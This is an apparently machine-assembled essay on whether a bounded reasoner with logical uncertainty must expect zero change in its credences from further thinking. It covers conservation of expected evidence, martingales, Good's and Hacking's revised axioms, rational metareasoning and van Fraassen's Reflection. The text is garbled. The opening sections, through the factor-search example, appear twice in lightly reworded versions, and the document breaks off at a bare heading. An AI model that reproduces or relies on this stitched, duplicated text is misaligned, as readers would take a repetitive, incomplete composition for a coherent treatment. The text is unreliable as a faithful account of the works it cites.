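# Whether a Bounded Reasoner Should Be Able to Predict How Further Thinking Will Change Its Beliefs

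## Changing one's mind by thinking, and the rule that expected change should be zero

A reasoner that gets no new data can still change its mind by working out more of what its existing data imply. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, describes a first-year logic student who has just learned the method of truth tables and has to work out whether Peirce's law, the formula ((p → q) → p) → p, is always true, where the arrow means "if … then". The student understands every symbol, and more data would not help. Pettigrew sees nothing irrational in the student starting out less than certain that the formula always holds and growing more certain as each of the four rows of the table comes out true.

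According to a rule of probability theory, a reasoner should not expect new observations to raise or lower its confidence on average. If it expects to be more confident tomorrow, it should already be more confident today. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and rational belief, and computer scientists have asked whether the rule also covers changes that come from the reasoner's own calculating. The answer is not obvious, because the usual argument for the rule assumes a reasoner with no calculating left to do.

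A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. For example, someone with credence 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow thinks rain is 70% likely. A bounded reasoner has limited time and computation, so it does not see everything that follows from what it knows.

### Uncertainty about the world and uncertainty about what follows

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty using the example of a computer whose program we know. We might be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss we did not see. This is empirical uncertainty, and no amount of thinking will tell us how the coin landed. Or the program might compute whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even or odd, which we have not worked out. In that case our uncertainty is logical, and we could remove it by calculation alone. *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines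 logical uncertainty as uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs. Most practical problems involve both empirical and logical uncertainty.

For betting purposes, logical uncertainty feels much like empirical uncertainty. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, observes that most people would give each possible value of the digit of pi in position 10^100 a credence of about 1/10. They would do this even though the digit isn't random, and even though mathematicians had not proved, when Yuan wrote, that the digits of pi appear equally often in the long run. Logical evidence can also fall well short of proof. Zhang's bound on the gaps between primes did not settle the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, but Garrabrant and colleagues felt tempted to raise their credence in the conjecture when he proved it.

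The standard axioms of probability leave no room for changing one's mind by thinking alone. Garrabrant and colleagues explain why. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and suppose that φ is true. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, since anything implies a mathematical truth. The axioms require at least as much credence in a consequence as in whatever implies it, so a reasoner who obeys them must be as certain of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. Epistemologists call this idealisation logical omniscience, and no reasoner can reach it by trying harder. *Embedded Agency* compares logical implications to a tree that outgrows any container, so any credences a computer could produce must leave some consequences out.

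### Where the rule comes from

Let H be a claim and E something the reasoner may or may not observe. Write P(H) for its present credence in H, and P(H | E) for its credence in H on the supposition that E is true. The derivation takes two lines:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E)

The first line is the law of total probability, since if H is true, it is true either with E or without it. The second applies the definition of conditional probability to each term. Suppose the reasoner updates as Bayesians recommend, adopting P(H | E) as its new credence if it sees E and P(H | not-E) if it doesn't. Then the right-hand side of the second line is the average of its possible later credences, each weighted by how likely it is, and the left-hand side is its current credence. With more than two possible observations, the sum has more terms but the argument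 is the same.

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the theorem its current name in the essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. The reference page on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning, lists the older names "law of total expectation" and "law of iterated expectations". It also includes the advice that anyone who can foresee their belief changing in a particular direction should change it now. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a murder mystery. If a detective knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince her that Miss Scarlet did it, she already believes so today.

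Yudkowsky illustrates the theorem with reasoning that violates it. In 1631 the priest Friedrich Spee, who heard the confessions of condemned witches, described how their accusers reasoned. They took an evil life as proof of a woman's guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, because witches take care to seem virtuous. They treated both fear and calm in prison as proof too. The theorem rules this out because P(H) is an average of P(H | E) and P(H | not-E), and an average cannot be lower than both of the numbers being averaged. If a good life raises the credence in guilt, an evil life has to lower it.

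The same condition applies to a whole history of credences. Let c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on be a reasoner's credences in one fixed claim at successive times. The sequence has the martingale property if, at every time t, the expected value of the next credence, given everything the reasoner has learned up to t, equals the present one:

E[cₜ₊₁ | what the reasoner knows at t] = cₜ

The word "martingale" comes from the mathematics of gambling, where it describes a player's fortune in a fair game. A reasoner who always expects no net change in its credence from one day to the next also expects none over a year. A reasoner whose credence has risen three days running has no reason to expect a rise on the fourth. If the reasoner is sure that the question will eventually be settled, so that its last credence will be 0 or 1, its present credence equals its probability of ending at 1.

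### The average, not the direction

You can sometimes predict which way you will change your mind without breaking the rule, as arithmetic shows. People often wrongly shorten the rule to say that you can't.

Suppose a reasoner has credence 0.1 that a certain large number is prime. It is about to search for small factors, with a 0.2 chance of finding one and a 0.8 chance of finding none. If it finds a factor, the number is not prime and the credence falls to 0. If it finds none, the credence rises. Because the search would certainly find no factor if the number were prime, Bayes' theorem gives a new credence of 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125.

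| Result of the search | Chance | New credence | Change | Chance × change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A small factor | 0.2 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.02 |
| No small factor | 0.8 | 0.125 | +0.025 | +0.02 |

The reasoner is 80% sure that its credence will rise from 0.1 to 0.125, and 20% sure that it will fall to 0. The average of its later credences is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1, which equals its current credence, because the likely rise is a quarter the size of the unlikely fall.

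The numbers are close to realistic. Yuan notes that, by the prime number theorem, a reasonable credence before any divisibility test that a large number N is prime is about 1 / ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a seventeen-digit number, that is roughly 1/38. If the reasoner has already checked that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide the number, only 8 in every 30 numbers remain candidates, and the credence rises to about 0.1. Testing 7 and 11 next has about a 0.22 chance of finding a factor.

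Demski (2019), in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, illustrates the general point about direction and size with a universal law that the reasoner mostly believes. A counterexample could turn up at any moment and destroy the belief, but usually none does, and each moment without one must raise the credence a little. The reasoner can therefore be as confident that its belief in the law will grow as it is in the law itself. Demski adds that the same thing happens to an ordinary Bayesian looking out of a window for black swans, so the effect does not depend on logical uncertainty.

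Over repeated searches, the credence is a martingale. It climbs from 0.1 to 0.125 and onward as long as each new search finds nothing, and drops to 0 for good once a factor is found. The chance that it ever reaches 0.5 is 0.2. At that point half of the surviving candidates are prime. All the primes, which are 0.1 of the original cases, have survived, so an equal share of composites must have survived too. Someone who looked only at the surviving candidates would see only rising credences and might suspect a bias, but they would be leaving out the numbers whose credence fell to 0.

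### What the rule asks of a reasoner with work left to do

The factor search applied the theorem to a reasoner who does not satisfy its premises. Arithmetic settles whether the number has a small factor, so a reasoner who fully satisfied the axioms would already have credence 0 or 1 in every line of the table. No further calculation could change those credences, so the expected change from thinking would trivially be zero. The example still worked because I chose credences that fit together.

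## Changing one's mind by thinking, and the rule that expected change should be zero

A reasoner can hold all the data it will ever get and still change its mind, because it has not finished working out what the data imply. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, describes a first-year logic student who has just learned truth tables and has to determine whether Peirce's law, the formula ((p → q) → p) → p, is always true, where the arrow means "if … then". The student understands every symbol, and no further empirical evidence would help. Yet the student starts out less than certain that the formula always holds and grows more certain as each of the four rows of the table comes out true, which Pettigrew does not consider irrational.

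According to a rule in probability theory, a reasoner should not expect new observations to raise or lower its confidence on average. If it expects to be more confident tomorrow, it should be more confident today. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and rational belief, and computer scientists have both considered whether the rule also covers changes that come from the reasoner's own calculating. The answer is not obvious, because the usual argument for the rule assumes a reasoner with no calculating left to do.

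A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. For example, someone with credence 0.7 in rain tomorrow thinks rain is 70% likely. A bounded reasoner has limited time and computation, so it does not see everything that follows from what it knows.

### Uncertainty about the world and uncertainty about what follows

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a computer to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Even if we know exactly which program the computer runs, we might be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss we did not see. This is empirical uncertainty, because thinking alone cannot show how the coin landed. We might also be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even or odd, and we have not done the calculation. This is logical uncertainty, which thought or calculation alone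 could remove. *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines logical uncertainty as uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs. Most practical problems involve both kinds.

When betting, uncertainty about a mathematical fact feels much like uncertainty about a chance event. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks for the digit of pi in position 10^100 and expects readers to give each of the ten candidates a credence of about 1/10, even though the digit isn't random and mathematicians had not proved, when Yuan wrote, that the digits of pi turn up equally often in the long run. Logical evidence can also fall well short of proof. When Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues felt tempted to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, although the theorem did not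 settle it.

The standard axioms of probability leave no room for changing one's mind by thinking. Garrabrant and colleagues explain why. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and suppose that φ is true. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, since anything implies a mathematical truth. The axioms require at least as much credence in a consequence as in whatever implies it, so a reasoner who obeys them must be as certain of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. Epistemologists call this idealisation logical omniscience, and no reasoner can reach it by trying harder. According to *Embedded Agency*, the tree of logical implications grows too large for anything to contain, so any credences a computer could produce must leave some implications out.

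### Where the rule comes from

Let H be a claim and E something the reasoner may or may not observe. Write P(H) for its present credence in H, and P(H | E) for its credence in H on the supposition that E is true. The derivation takes two lines:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E)

The first line is the law of total probability, which holds because H, if true, is true either with E or without it. The second rewrites each term using the definition of conditional probability. Suppose the reasoner updates as Bayesians recommend, adopting P(H | E) as its new credence if it sees E and P(H | not-E) if it doesn't. Then the right-hand side of the second line is the average of its possible later credences, weighted by their probabilities, and the left-hand side is its current credence. With more than two possible observations, the sum has more terms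 but the argument is the same.

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the theorem its current name in the essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. The reference page on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning, lists the older names "law of total expectation" and "law of iterated expectations". It also includes the practical advice that anyone who can foresee which way their belief will change should change it now. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a murder mystery. If a detective knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince her that Miss Scarlet did it, she already believes it today.

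Yudkowsky illustrates the theorem with reasoning that violates it. In 1631 Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, described how their accusers reasoned. They took both an evil life and a good one as proof of a woman's guilt, the good one because witches take care to seem virtuous. Both fear and calm in prison counted as proof too. The theorem rules this out because P(H) is an average of P(H | E) and P(H | not-E), and an average cannot lie below both, so if a good life raises the credence in guilt, an evil life must lower it.

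The same condition applies to a whole history of credences. Let c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on be a reasoner's credences in one fixed claim at successive times. The sequence has the martingale property if, at every time t, the expected value of the next credence, given everything the reasoner has learned up to t, equals the present one:

E[cₜ₊₁ | what the reasoner knows at t] = cₜ

The same equation describes a gambler's fortune in a fair game. If it holds at each step, it also holds over any longer period, so a reasoner who expects no net change from each day to the next expects none by next year either. Even if a credence has risen three days in a row, the reasoner has no reason to expect it to rise, on average, on the fourth. If the reasoner is sure that it will eventually settle the question, so that its final credence will be 0 or 1, then its present credence equals the probability it assigns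 to ending at 1.

### The average, not the direction

You can sometimes predict which way you will change your mind even when your expected change is zero, as simple arithmetic shows. The rule is therefore misstated when people shorten it, as they often do, to "you cannot predict which way you will change your mind".

A reasoner has credence 0.1 that a certain large number is prime. It is about to search for small factors and gives the search a 0.2 chance of finding one. Finding a factor would lower its credence to 0, while finding none would raise it to 0.125. The search never finds a factor of a prime, so the probability that the number is prime and the search finds nothing is 0.1. By Bayes' theorem, the new credence is this 0.1 divided by the 0.8 chance of finding nothing.

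| Result of the search | Chance | New credence | Change | Chance × change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A small factor | 0.2 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.02 |
| No small factor | 0.8 | 0.125 | +0.025 | +0.02 |

The reasoner is 80% sure that its credence will rise from 0.1 to 0.125, and 20% sure that it will fall to 0. Its expected later credence is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1, the same as its current credence, because the rise is four times as likely as the fall but a quarter of the size.

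These figures are close to realistic. Yuan notes that, by the prime number theorem, a reasonable credence that a large number N is prime, before any divisibility test, is about 1 / ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a seventeen-digit number, that is roughly 1/38. If the reasoner has already checked that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide the number, the credence rises to about 0.1, because only 8 in every 30 numbers pass this check. The chance that 7 or 11 divides the number is then about 0.22.

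Demski (2019), in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, illustrates the general point about direction and size with a universal law that the reasoner already mostly believes. A counterexample could turn up at any moment and destroy the belief, but usually none does, and each moment without one has to raise the credence a little. The reasoner can therefore be as confident that its belief in the law will grow as it is in the law itself. Demski adds that this does not depend on logical uncertainty, since an ordinary Bayesian birdwatcher who thinks that all swans are white is in the same position.

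Over repeated searches for a factor, the credence that a number is prime is a martingale. It climbs from 0.1 to 0.125 and onward as long as each search finds nothing, and it drops to 0 for good if a search finds a factor. The chance that it ever reaches 0.5 is 0.2. At that point half of the surviving candidates are prime, and since every prime survives, the survivors consist of the primes, which are 0.1 of the original cases, and an equal share of composites. Someone who looked only at the surviving numbers would miss the credences that fell to 0, see only rising ones, and might suspect a bias.

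### What the rule asks of a reasoner with work left to do

The factor search example applied the theorem to a reasoner whom its premises do not describe. Arithmetic settles whether the number has a small factor and whether it is prime. A reasoner who fully satisfied the axioms would therefore already have credence 0 or 1 that the number is prime, and no further calculation could change that credence, so the expected change from thinking would be trivially zero. The example gave the result the theorem predicts only because the credences in it happened to fit together.

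A reasoner's current credence may not match the average of its possible later credences. Suppose it has credence 0.1 that the number is prime, gives a 0.8 chance that a search for factors will find none, and would in fact move to 0.2 if that happened. Finding a factor would lower its credence to 0, so by its own figures the average is 0.16, and it ought to expect a rise of 0.06. To notice this, it has to multiply 0.8 by 0.2 and compare the result with 0.1, which a bounded reasoner may not have done. That takes little computation, but checking thousands of interlocking credences against each other may be far beyond it.

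A bounded reasoner also cannot always list what its thinking might turn up, whereas in the derivation E and not-E cover every case. For example, someone who starts dividing the number by 7 and 11 may notice that it is one less than a perfect square, and therefore composite, without ever having considered that it might have this form or given that a probability.

When a bounded reasoner is about to compute further on a fixed claim, must the expected change in its credence be zero, and by whose expectation? If the expected change is not zero, is the reasoner irrational, or is this only a result of its limits?

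Whether a change in belief is predictable depends on who is predicting it. Suppose a reasoner initially assigns each number of a certain kind a 0.1 probability of being prime, although only one in twenty of them is. The reasoner may expect no net change from further work, but a statistician who has studied its record will predict an average fall of 0.05 once it has settled all the cases. This fall is a predictable drift, meaning a change whose average, given what a named predictor knows, is not zero. Here the drift is predictable for the statistician but not for the reasoner. That is a fault in the reasoner if it had the same record and could have done the same calculation. The difference in predictability alone does not show a fault, since a person who has peeked at a coin can also predict how everyone else's credence will move.

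By Pettigrew's rough standard for when such criticism is fair, being rational means doing the best one can with limited resources, as judged from one's own limited perspective. It then seems fair to criticize a reasoner for skipping one multiplication, but not for missing a pattern that would take a century to compute. Most real cases fall between these two, and people disagree about them, defending five different views.

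- A computation is one more observation, so the full rule applies to it: Pettigrew, building on the philosopher Ian Hacking, holds that logical and empirical learning both work by ruling out possibilities that the reasoner had left open.
- Present credence should equal expected future credence whatever causes the change, a demand that goes back to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's principle of Reflection.
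- Only drift that somebody could cheaply exploit has to vanish, and Garrabrant and colleagues make this precise by asking that no efficiently computable betting strategy should earn unlimited profits from the reasoner at limited risk.
- An estimate should be unpredictable relative to the arguments considered so far, so that nobody who knows only those arguments could tell which way, on average, the next one will push it.
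- A rational reasoner can expect its belief to drift, because it can be rationally unsure what its own evidence supports, and Dorst (2016), in *Evidence*, argues that standard Reflection principles are too strong to leave room for that kind of doubt.

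## The view that a computation is one more observation

The rule is trivial for a logically omniscient reasoner, since no calculation can change its credences. Schwarz (2022), in *Higher-order evidence and non-ideal rationality*, uses a multiplication to show how badly this ideal fits people. Someone correctly works out that 23 × 17 = 391, then gets misleading evidence that they made a mistake. Most people would become less sure of the answer. The ideal reasoner would stay certain, because 23 × 17 is 391 in every possible world and so the answer has probability 1 given any evidence.

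Schwarz grants that people ought in some sense to be logically omniscient, but says this sense is practically useless because it cannot guide anyone. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, was unsolved when Schwarz wrote. A person who insisted on it would be irrational, even if it is true and an ideal reasoner would be certain of it. The philosopher Declan Smithies agreed in a reply, and added that people who try to meet the ideal standard may end up less rational than people who follow a lower standard they can reliably meet.

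### Where the derivation breaks

Giving up omniscience makes room for learning by calculation, but it can also break the derivation of the rule. The first line of the derivation was

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

This line assumes that the reasoner gives H the same credence as the logically equivalent statement "either H and E, or H and not-E". It also assumes additivity, which means that the credence in the longer statement is the sum of the credences in its two halves, because the halves exclude each other. A reasoner that has not compared its credences may violate either assumption without noticing.

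The reasoner with ill-fitting credences in the factor search did this. Its credences implied 0.16 for "prime, and the search finds nothing" and 0 for "prime, and the search finds a factor". So the halves add up to 0.16 while the whole, "prime", has 0.1, and the first line is false of this reasoner. The second line only rewrites 0.16 as 0.8 × 0.2, which does no harm. (If the reasoner instead had credence 0.1 in "prime, and the search finds nothing" and still moved to 0.2 after an unsuccessful search, the first line would hold and the fault would lie in how it updated.)

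A bookmaker could make money from the mismatch. The bookmaker sells the reasoner a ticket for 0.16 that pays 1 if the number is prime and the search finds nothing, and buys from it a ticket for 0.10 that pays 1 if the number is prime. Both prices look fair to the reasoner. If the number is prime, both tickets pay 1, and if it is composite, neither pays anything, so the reasoner loses 0.06 either way. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable alone but certain to lose money together.

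The post *Thoughts on logical Dutch book arguments* imagines a bookmaker who is exactly as ignorant of logic as the reasoner. Both know the results of certain searches for contradictions. If a search has derived a contradiction from "not φ", the reasoner must be certain of φ, or the bookmaker can exploit it. If no search has done so yet, the reasoner may be unsure of φ, even if φ is a logical truth. The betting argument for the axioms of probability therefore supports them only relative to what the reasoner has already computed.

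### Possibilities the reasoner has not ruled out

The statistician Good (1950), in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, had already suggested a similar change to the axioms. The axiom that gives equivalent statements the same probability would apply only "if you have seen" that they are equivalent. This would allow a probability of about 1/10 that the millionth digit of pi is a 7.

With this change, a reasoner becomes certain of a theorem when it proves it. A set of beliefs that turns out to be contradictory "is now unreasonable", whereas under the old theory it was unreasonable from the start. Good expected most of probability theory to survive, though he did not work this out in the book, and he thought the change had practical uses. For example, applied mathematicians often save time by assuming that a sequence is close to its limit because its last three terms are close together,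 and chess players take similar shortcuts. In later work on computer chess, Good called a probability that changes through thinking alone a "dynamic probability", as when a player studies a position and revises the chance of winning before anyone moves.

Ian Hacking's 1967 paper "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability" relaxes the standard theory's notion of possibility, which is logical consistency. Hacking counts a state of affairs as possible for a person if that person does not know it to be false. He also drops the assumption that people know whatever follows from what they know. A person may know p, and know that p implies q, and still not know q because they have never drawn the inference.

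Schwarz gives a good example of this in a different discussion. From an office window, Schwarz sees a building with four floors and a drainpipe down the middle. The windows form a grid, the two halves match, and the ground floor has three windows to the left of the pipe. These facts entail that there are 24 windows, but Schwarz does not see that there are 24. On Hacking's account, 20 windows remains a possibility for Schwarz until someone does the multiplication.

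Haim Gaifman's 2004 paper "Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements" applies the probability axioms only to a restricted set of sentences that the reasoner is currently considering. The reasoner's probabilities must respect the proofs it can carry out within that set, but they need not respect proofs that use sentences outside it. Thinking further can mean adding sentences to the set, which lets the reasoner carry out more proofs.

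A list of open possibilities is enough to restore the rule. Give each possibility a weight, so that the weights add up to 1. Each possibility must specify whether H is true and what the computation will output, but it need not be logically consistent. The reasoner's credence in H is the total weight of the possibilities in which H is true. When it sees the output, it crosses out every possibility with a different output and scales up the rest so that they again add up to 1. Writing w(o) for the total weight of the possibilities with output o, and w(H, o) for the part of that weight in which H is also true, the expected new credence is

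Σ w(o) × [w(H, o) / w(o)] = Σ w(H, o) = P(H)

where the sum runs over all outputs with positive weight. The factor w(o) cancels, leaving the total weight of the possibilities in which H is true, which is the present credence. Consistency plays no part in the calculation. It matters only that each possibility contains exactly one output and that the reasoner responds to the output by crossing out and rescaling.

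In the factor search, the reasoner considered three possibilities: the number is prime (weight 0.1), it is composite with a small factor (0.2), or it is composite without one (0.7). Only one of these is logically possible for any particular number. The list leaves out a prime with a small factor because the reasoner has already recognized that this is impossible. If the search finds nothing, the reasoner crosses out the second possibility and rescales the other two weights, which gives the prime the same 0.125 as Bayes' theorem did.

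The same method works for Pettigrew's logic student. Before filling in the truth table for Peirce's law, the student can imagine each of the four rows coming out true or false, which gives 16 combinations, only one of them logically possible. Suppose the student gives each row a 0.9 chance of coming out true, independently of the others. The student's credence that the formula is always true is then 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. As the rows come out true, it rises to about 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and finally 1. Before checking each row, the student sees a 0.9 chance that this credence will rise and a 0.1 chance that it will fall to 0, and its expected value after the check equals its current value.

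People also make mistakes when they calculate, so they observe "my calculation gave 391", not "the answer is 391". Suppose someone thinks that 100 answers to 23 × 17 are equally likely, and that their multiplication is right 95% of the time, with mistakes spread evenly over the 99 wrong answers. If they get 391, their credence in that answer should be 0.95. If they then learn that they were so tired that they get only 70% of such problems right, with mistakes spread the same way, their credence should drop to 0.7. Schwarz found this response sensible in a real person but impossible for an ideal one.

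### Choosing what to compute

The view has been most useful in computer science, for programs that must decide what to calculate next. A chess program cannot follow every line of play, so it must judge which lines are worth following. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, credit the idea of treating this choice as a decision problem to Matheson, who in 1968 borrowed it from Howard's theory of the value of information. Good proposed it independently for chess in the same year. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald then turned it into a working method. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, a summary of part of their book *Do the Right Thing*, gives the central definitions. The estimated utility of an action is its expected utility given the results of the computations so far. The value of a further computation is the expected gain from being able to choose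 a better action, minus the utility lost by taking time to compute.

Suppose a reasoner must choose between option A, which it knows is worth 0, and option B, which it estimates is worth 0. If it thinks for longer, its estimate of B will become either +1 or −1, with equal chance. Choosing now gives it 0 on average. If it thinks first, half the time it will choose B and get 1, and otherwise it will choose A and get 0. Thinking is therefore worth 0.5 on average, ignoring the time and computation it uses. Thinking has this value even though the expected change in the estimate of B is zero, because the reasoner can choose B if the estimate rises and A if it falls.

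Now change the chances to 0.6 for +1 and 0.4 for −1, and suppose that the reasoner still estimates B at 0. By its own figures B is already worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so its estimate is wrong and it should prefer B to A before it thinks any further. The error also distorts its judgement of whether to think. It values thinking at 0.6, the improvement over an option worth 0, when the improvement over B is only 0.4. If thinking costs 0.5, the reasoner will pay for it and end up with 0.1 on average. It would have got 0.2 by choosing B immediately. (Finding and correcting such an error also takes some computation, which this comparison leaves out.)

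Hay and colleagues study programs that evaluate an option by simulating it many times, as Go programs do when they play out random continuations of a move. They define a joint probability distribution over the utilities of the options and the results of all the simulations. In one example, an option either succeeds or fails, and the program initially treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s successes in n simulations, it estimates the chance of success at (s + 1) / (n + 2). The estimate starts at 1/2, and the first simulation moves it to 2/3 or 1/3 with equal chance, so the expected change is zero.

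Suppose the alternative is a sure option worth 0.7, where success is worth 1 and failure 0. One simulation is useless, since even a success raises the estimate only to 2/3, too low to change the choice. Two successes would raise it to 3/4, which is enough. The chance of two successes is 1/3 and the gain is 0.05, so a pair of simulations is worth about 0.017 before subtracting for the computation used. A program that looks only one computation ahead will therefore stop too early. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, showed that the assumption behind such programs does not hold in general. Even so, their Othello program soundly beat alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. Their program examined significantly fewer positions and used the same evaluation function.

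Hay and colleagues prove that, under the best policy, the expected total cost of computing never exceeds the value of perfect information, which is the expected gain from learning every option's true utility at no cost. A particular run can still go on for much longer than expected. In another of their examples, one option succeeds half the time, while the other succeeds either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time, with equal probability. If 20 simulations of the uncertain option succeed and 20 fail, the program's credences are back where they started, so if it was worth thinking at the beginning, it is still worth thinking after those 40 simulations.

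In experiments, the selection rules that Hay and colleagues derived from this theory did better than UCB1, a widely used rule for choosing between uncertain options, both on simple selection problems and in Go. This is good evidence that programmers can usefully treat computations as observations. It is weaker evidence that every bounded reasoner must expect zero change, because the theory defines an estimate as an expected value given the results so far, and zero expected change follows from that definition. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes the problem more generally, with a function that specifies how each computation changes the reasoner's beliefs. That function could produce a predictable drift unless a joint probability distribution rules it out, and a programmer has to supply that distribution.

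In Liu's summary, one source is statistics on how earlier computations turned out. If searching deeper has lowered a program's estimates by 0.1 on average, a programmer can subtract 0.1 from them in advance. This works well for a game program, which runs the same few kinds of computation millions of times.

### How long the list has to be

A reasoner facing an unfamiliar problem is worse off, because it has no such records and the number of possibilities can grow very quickly. If twenty yes-or-no tests bear on a claim, there are more than a million possible combinations of results. In the general case, the reasoner needs to know how likely each combination is and what credence in the claim it would support. Running the twenty tests could easily take less work than figuring that out.

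Even for a single computation, predicting how each possible result would change a belief is sometimes harder than finding the answer. Suppose the claim is that a long program will eventually output a 7, and the reasoner is about to run the first half of it. At the halfway point the computer's memory will hold some long string of digits. To say in advance what credence each possible string would support, the reasoner might have to run the second half of the program from every one of them, which would be much more work than running the whole program once.

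Even the simple problems of Hay and colleagues carry some of this computational burden. When a simulated option competes with a sure one worth 1/2 and each simulation reduces the payoff by 0.001, they prove that the best policy runs at most 247 simulations. Finding that policy exactly may require a program to consider every combination of successes and failures up to that limit, about 31,000 combinations. Hay and colleagues consider this reasonable when simulations take a lot of computation or the decision is critical. For other cases they suggest approximations, one of which assumes that each computation affects the estimate of only one option.

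Defenders of the view can reply that a small list is usually enough. The factor search needed only three possibilities and the truth table sixteen, and in the simulation example the program only has to store its counts of successes and failures. Gaifman's restricted stock of sentences is designed to allow this. A person wondering whether a number is prime does not need an opinion about how every other open question in mathematics bears on it.

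A short list makes the rule easier to satisfy, perhaps too easy. Under Good's revised axiom, a reasoner that never checks whether two statements are equivalent can give them different probabilities forever without breaking the axiom. The theory of choosing computations partly answers this by implying that the reasoner should check when the expected benefit justifies the computation. But the reasoner needs credences about what the check will show in order to estimate that benefit, and those credences may also be poor because of equivalences it hasn't checked.

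The reply also does not help with implications that the reasoner has never conceived of, because they are not on its list and so have no weight. The reasoner could add a general item, "I will notice something I have not thought of", and use its record of past surprises to estimate how much such a surprise would lower its credence on average. Suppose the estimate is a fall from 0.1 to 0.04. If the reasoner then notices that the number is one less than a perfect square, its credence should drop to 0. It could not have worked out that response from the general item, which covers only the average effect of surprises.

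Defenders can point out that scientists also cannot list every theory or observation in advance, and few people conclude that Bayesian reasoning is useless to them. The comparison is partly fair, but a reasoner with unlimited computing power could list the possible empirical observations and would still have to wait to see which one occurred. When the evidence is logical, working out the full list of implications, and which of them hold, is the work that a bounded reasoner has not yet done.

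The view is convincing when the reasoner knows which computation it will run, understands the possible outputs, and has some idea what each would mean for the claim. In those cases, a nonzero expected change means that its present credence is mistaken. When thinking introduces a possibility the reasoner had not considered, the reasoner is no longer only ruling out possibilities, and the expected increases and decreases in its credence no longer have to cancel out.

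## The view that present belief should equal expected future belief, whatever causes the change

A reasoner that treats a computation as an observation needs a list of what the computation might show. It can do without the list if it instead estimates how confident it will be when it finishes. Someone who plans to spend an evening on a conjecture may have no idea what they will find, yet have a fair idea of where their credence will end up, perhaps from how earlier evenings went. If their credence is 0.5 now and they expect it to be 0.7 when they finish, something seems to have gone wrong, regardless of which arguments they find.

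Van Fraassen stated a principle of this kind in a 1984 paper, "Belief and the Will". The statistician Michael Goldstein had published a closely related one the year before.

### Reflection and Goldstein's condition

Let P₀ stand for the reasoner's credences today and c₁ for the credence it will have in H tomorrow. Van Fraassen's principle, Reflection, requires that for every possible value r

P₀(H | c₁ = r) = r

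On the supposition that it will have credence 0.8 tomorrow, the reasoner should have credence 0.8 today. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, describes people who satisfy the principle as treating their future selves as experts. Goldstein's condition concerns only the average:

P₀(H) = E₀[c₁]

Reflection implies Goldstein's condition. By the law of total probability, the present credence in H is a sum over the values that tomorrow's credence might take:

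P₀(H) = Σ P₀(H | c₁ = r) × P₀(c₁ = r)

Reflection lets us replace the first factor in each term by r. That leaves Σ r × P₀(c₁ = r), which is the expected value of tomorrow's credence.

Goldstein's condition does not imply Reflection. Suppose a reasoner has credence 0.5 in H, expects a day's thinking to move it to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, and knows that it gets carried away by its own arguments. Its current credence in H is only 0.7 conditional on ending at 0.9, and 0.3 conditional on ending at 0.1. The average of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.5, so Goldstein's condition holds, but Reflection fails at both values. A reasoner can therefore expect no change on average while distrusting every credence it might arrive at.

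Reflection and Goldstein's condition can differ even for a reasoner that makes no mistakes, when a sentence is about the reasoner's future credence in that same sentence. Let H be the sentence "tomorrow my credence in this sentence will be below 0.5". If tomorrow's credence is going to be 0.4, H is true, so on that supposition the reasoner should be certain of H, whereas Reflection prescribes 0.4. Goldstein's condition can still hold. If the reasoner thinks tomorrow's credence is equally likely to be just below 0.5 or just above, its current credence in H is 0.5, and its expected future credence is approximately 0.5. Garrabrant and colleagues adopt a weakened form of Reflection because of cases like this.

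Neither condition depends on what causes the change. A reasoner might raise a probability from 0.5 to 0.9 because it read a newspaper or because it finished a long division, and the same equations would apply.

### A bookmaker who trades in tomorrow's credence

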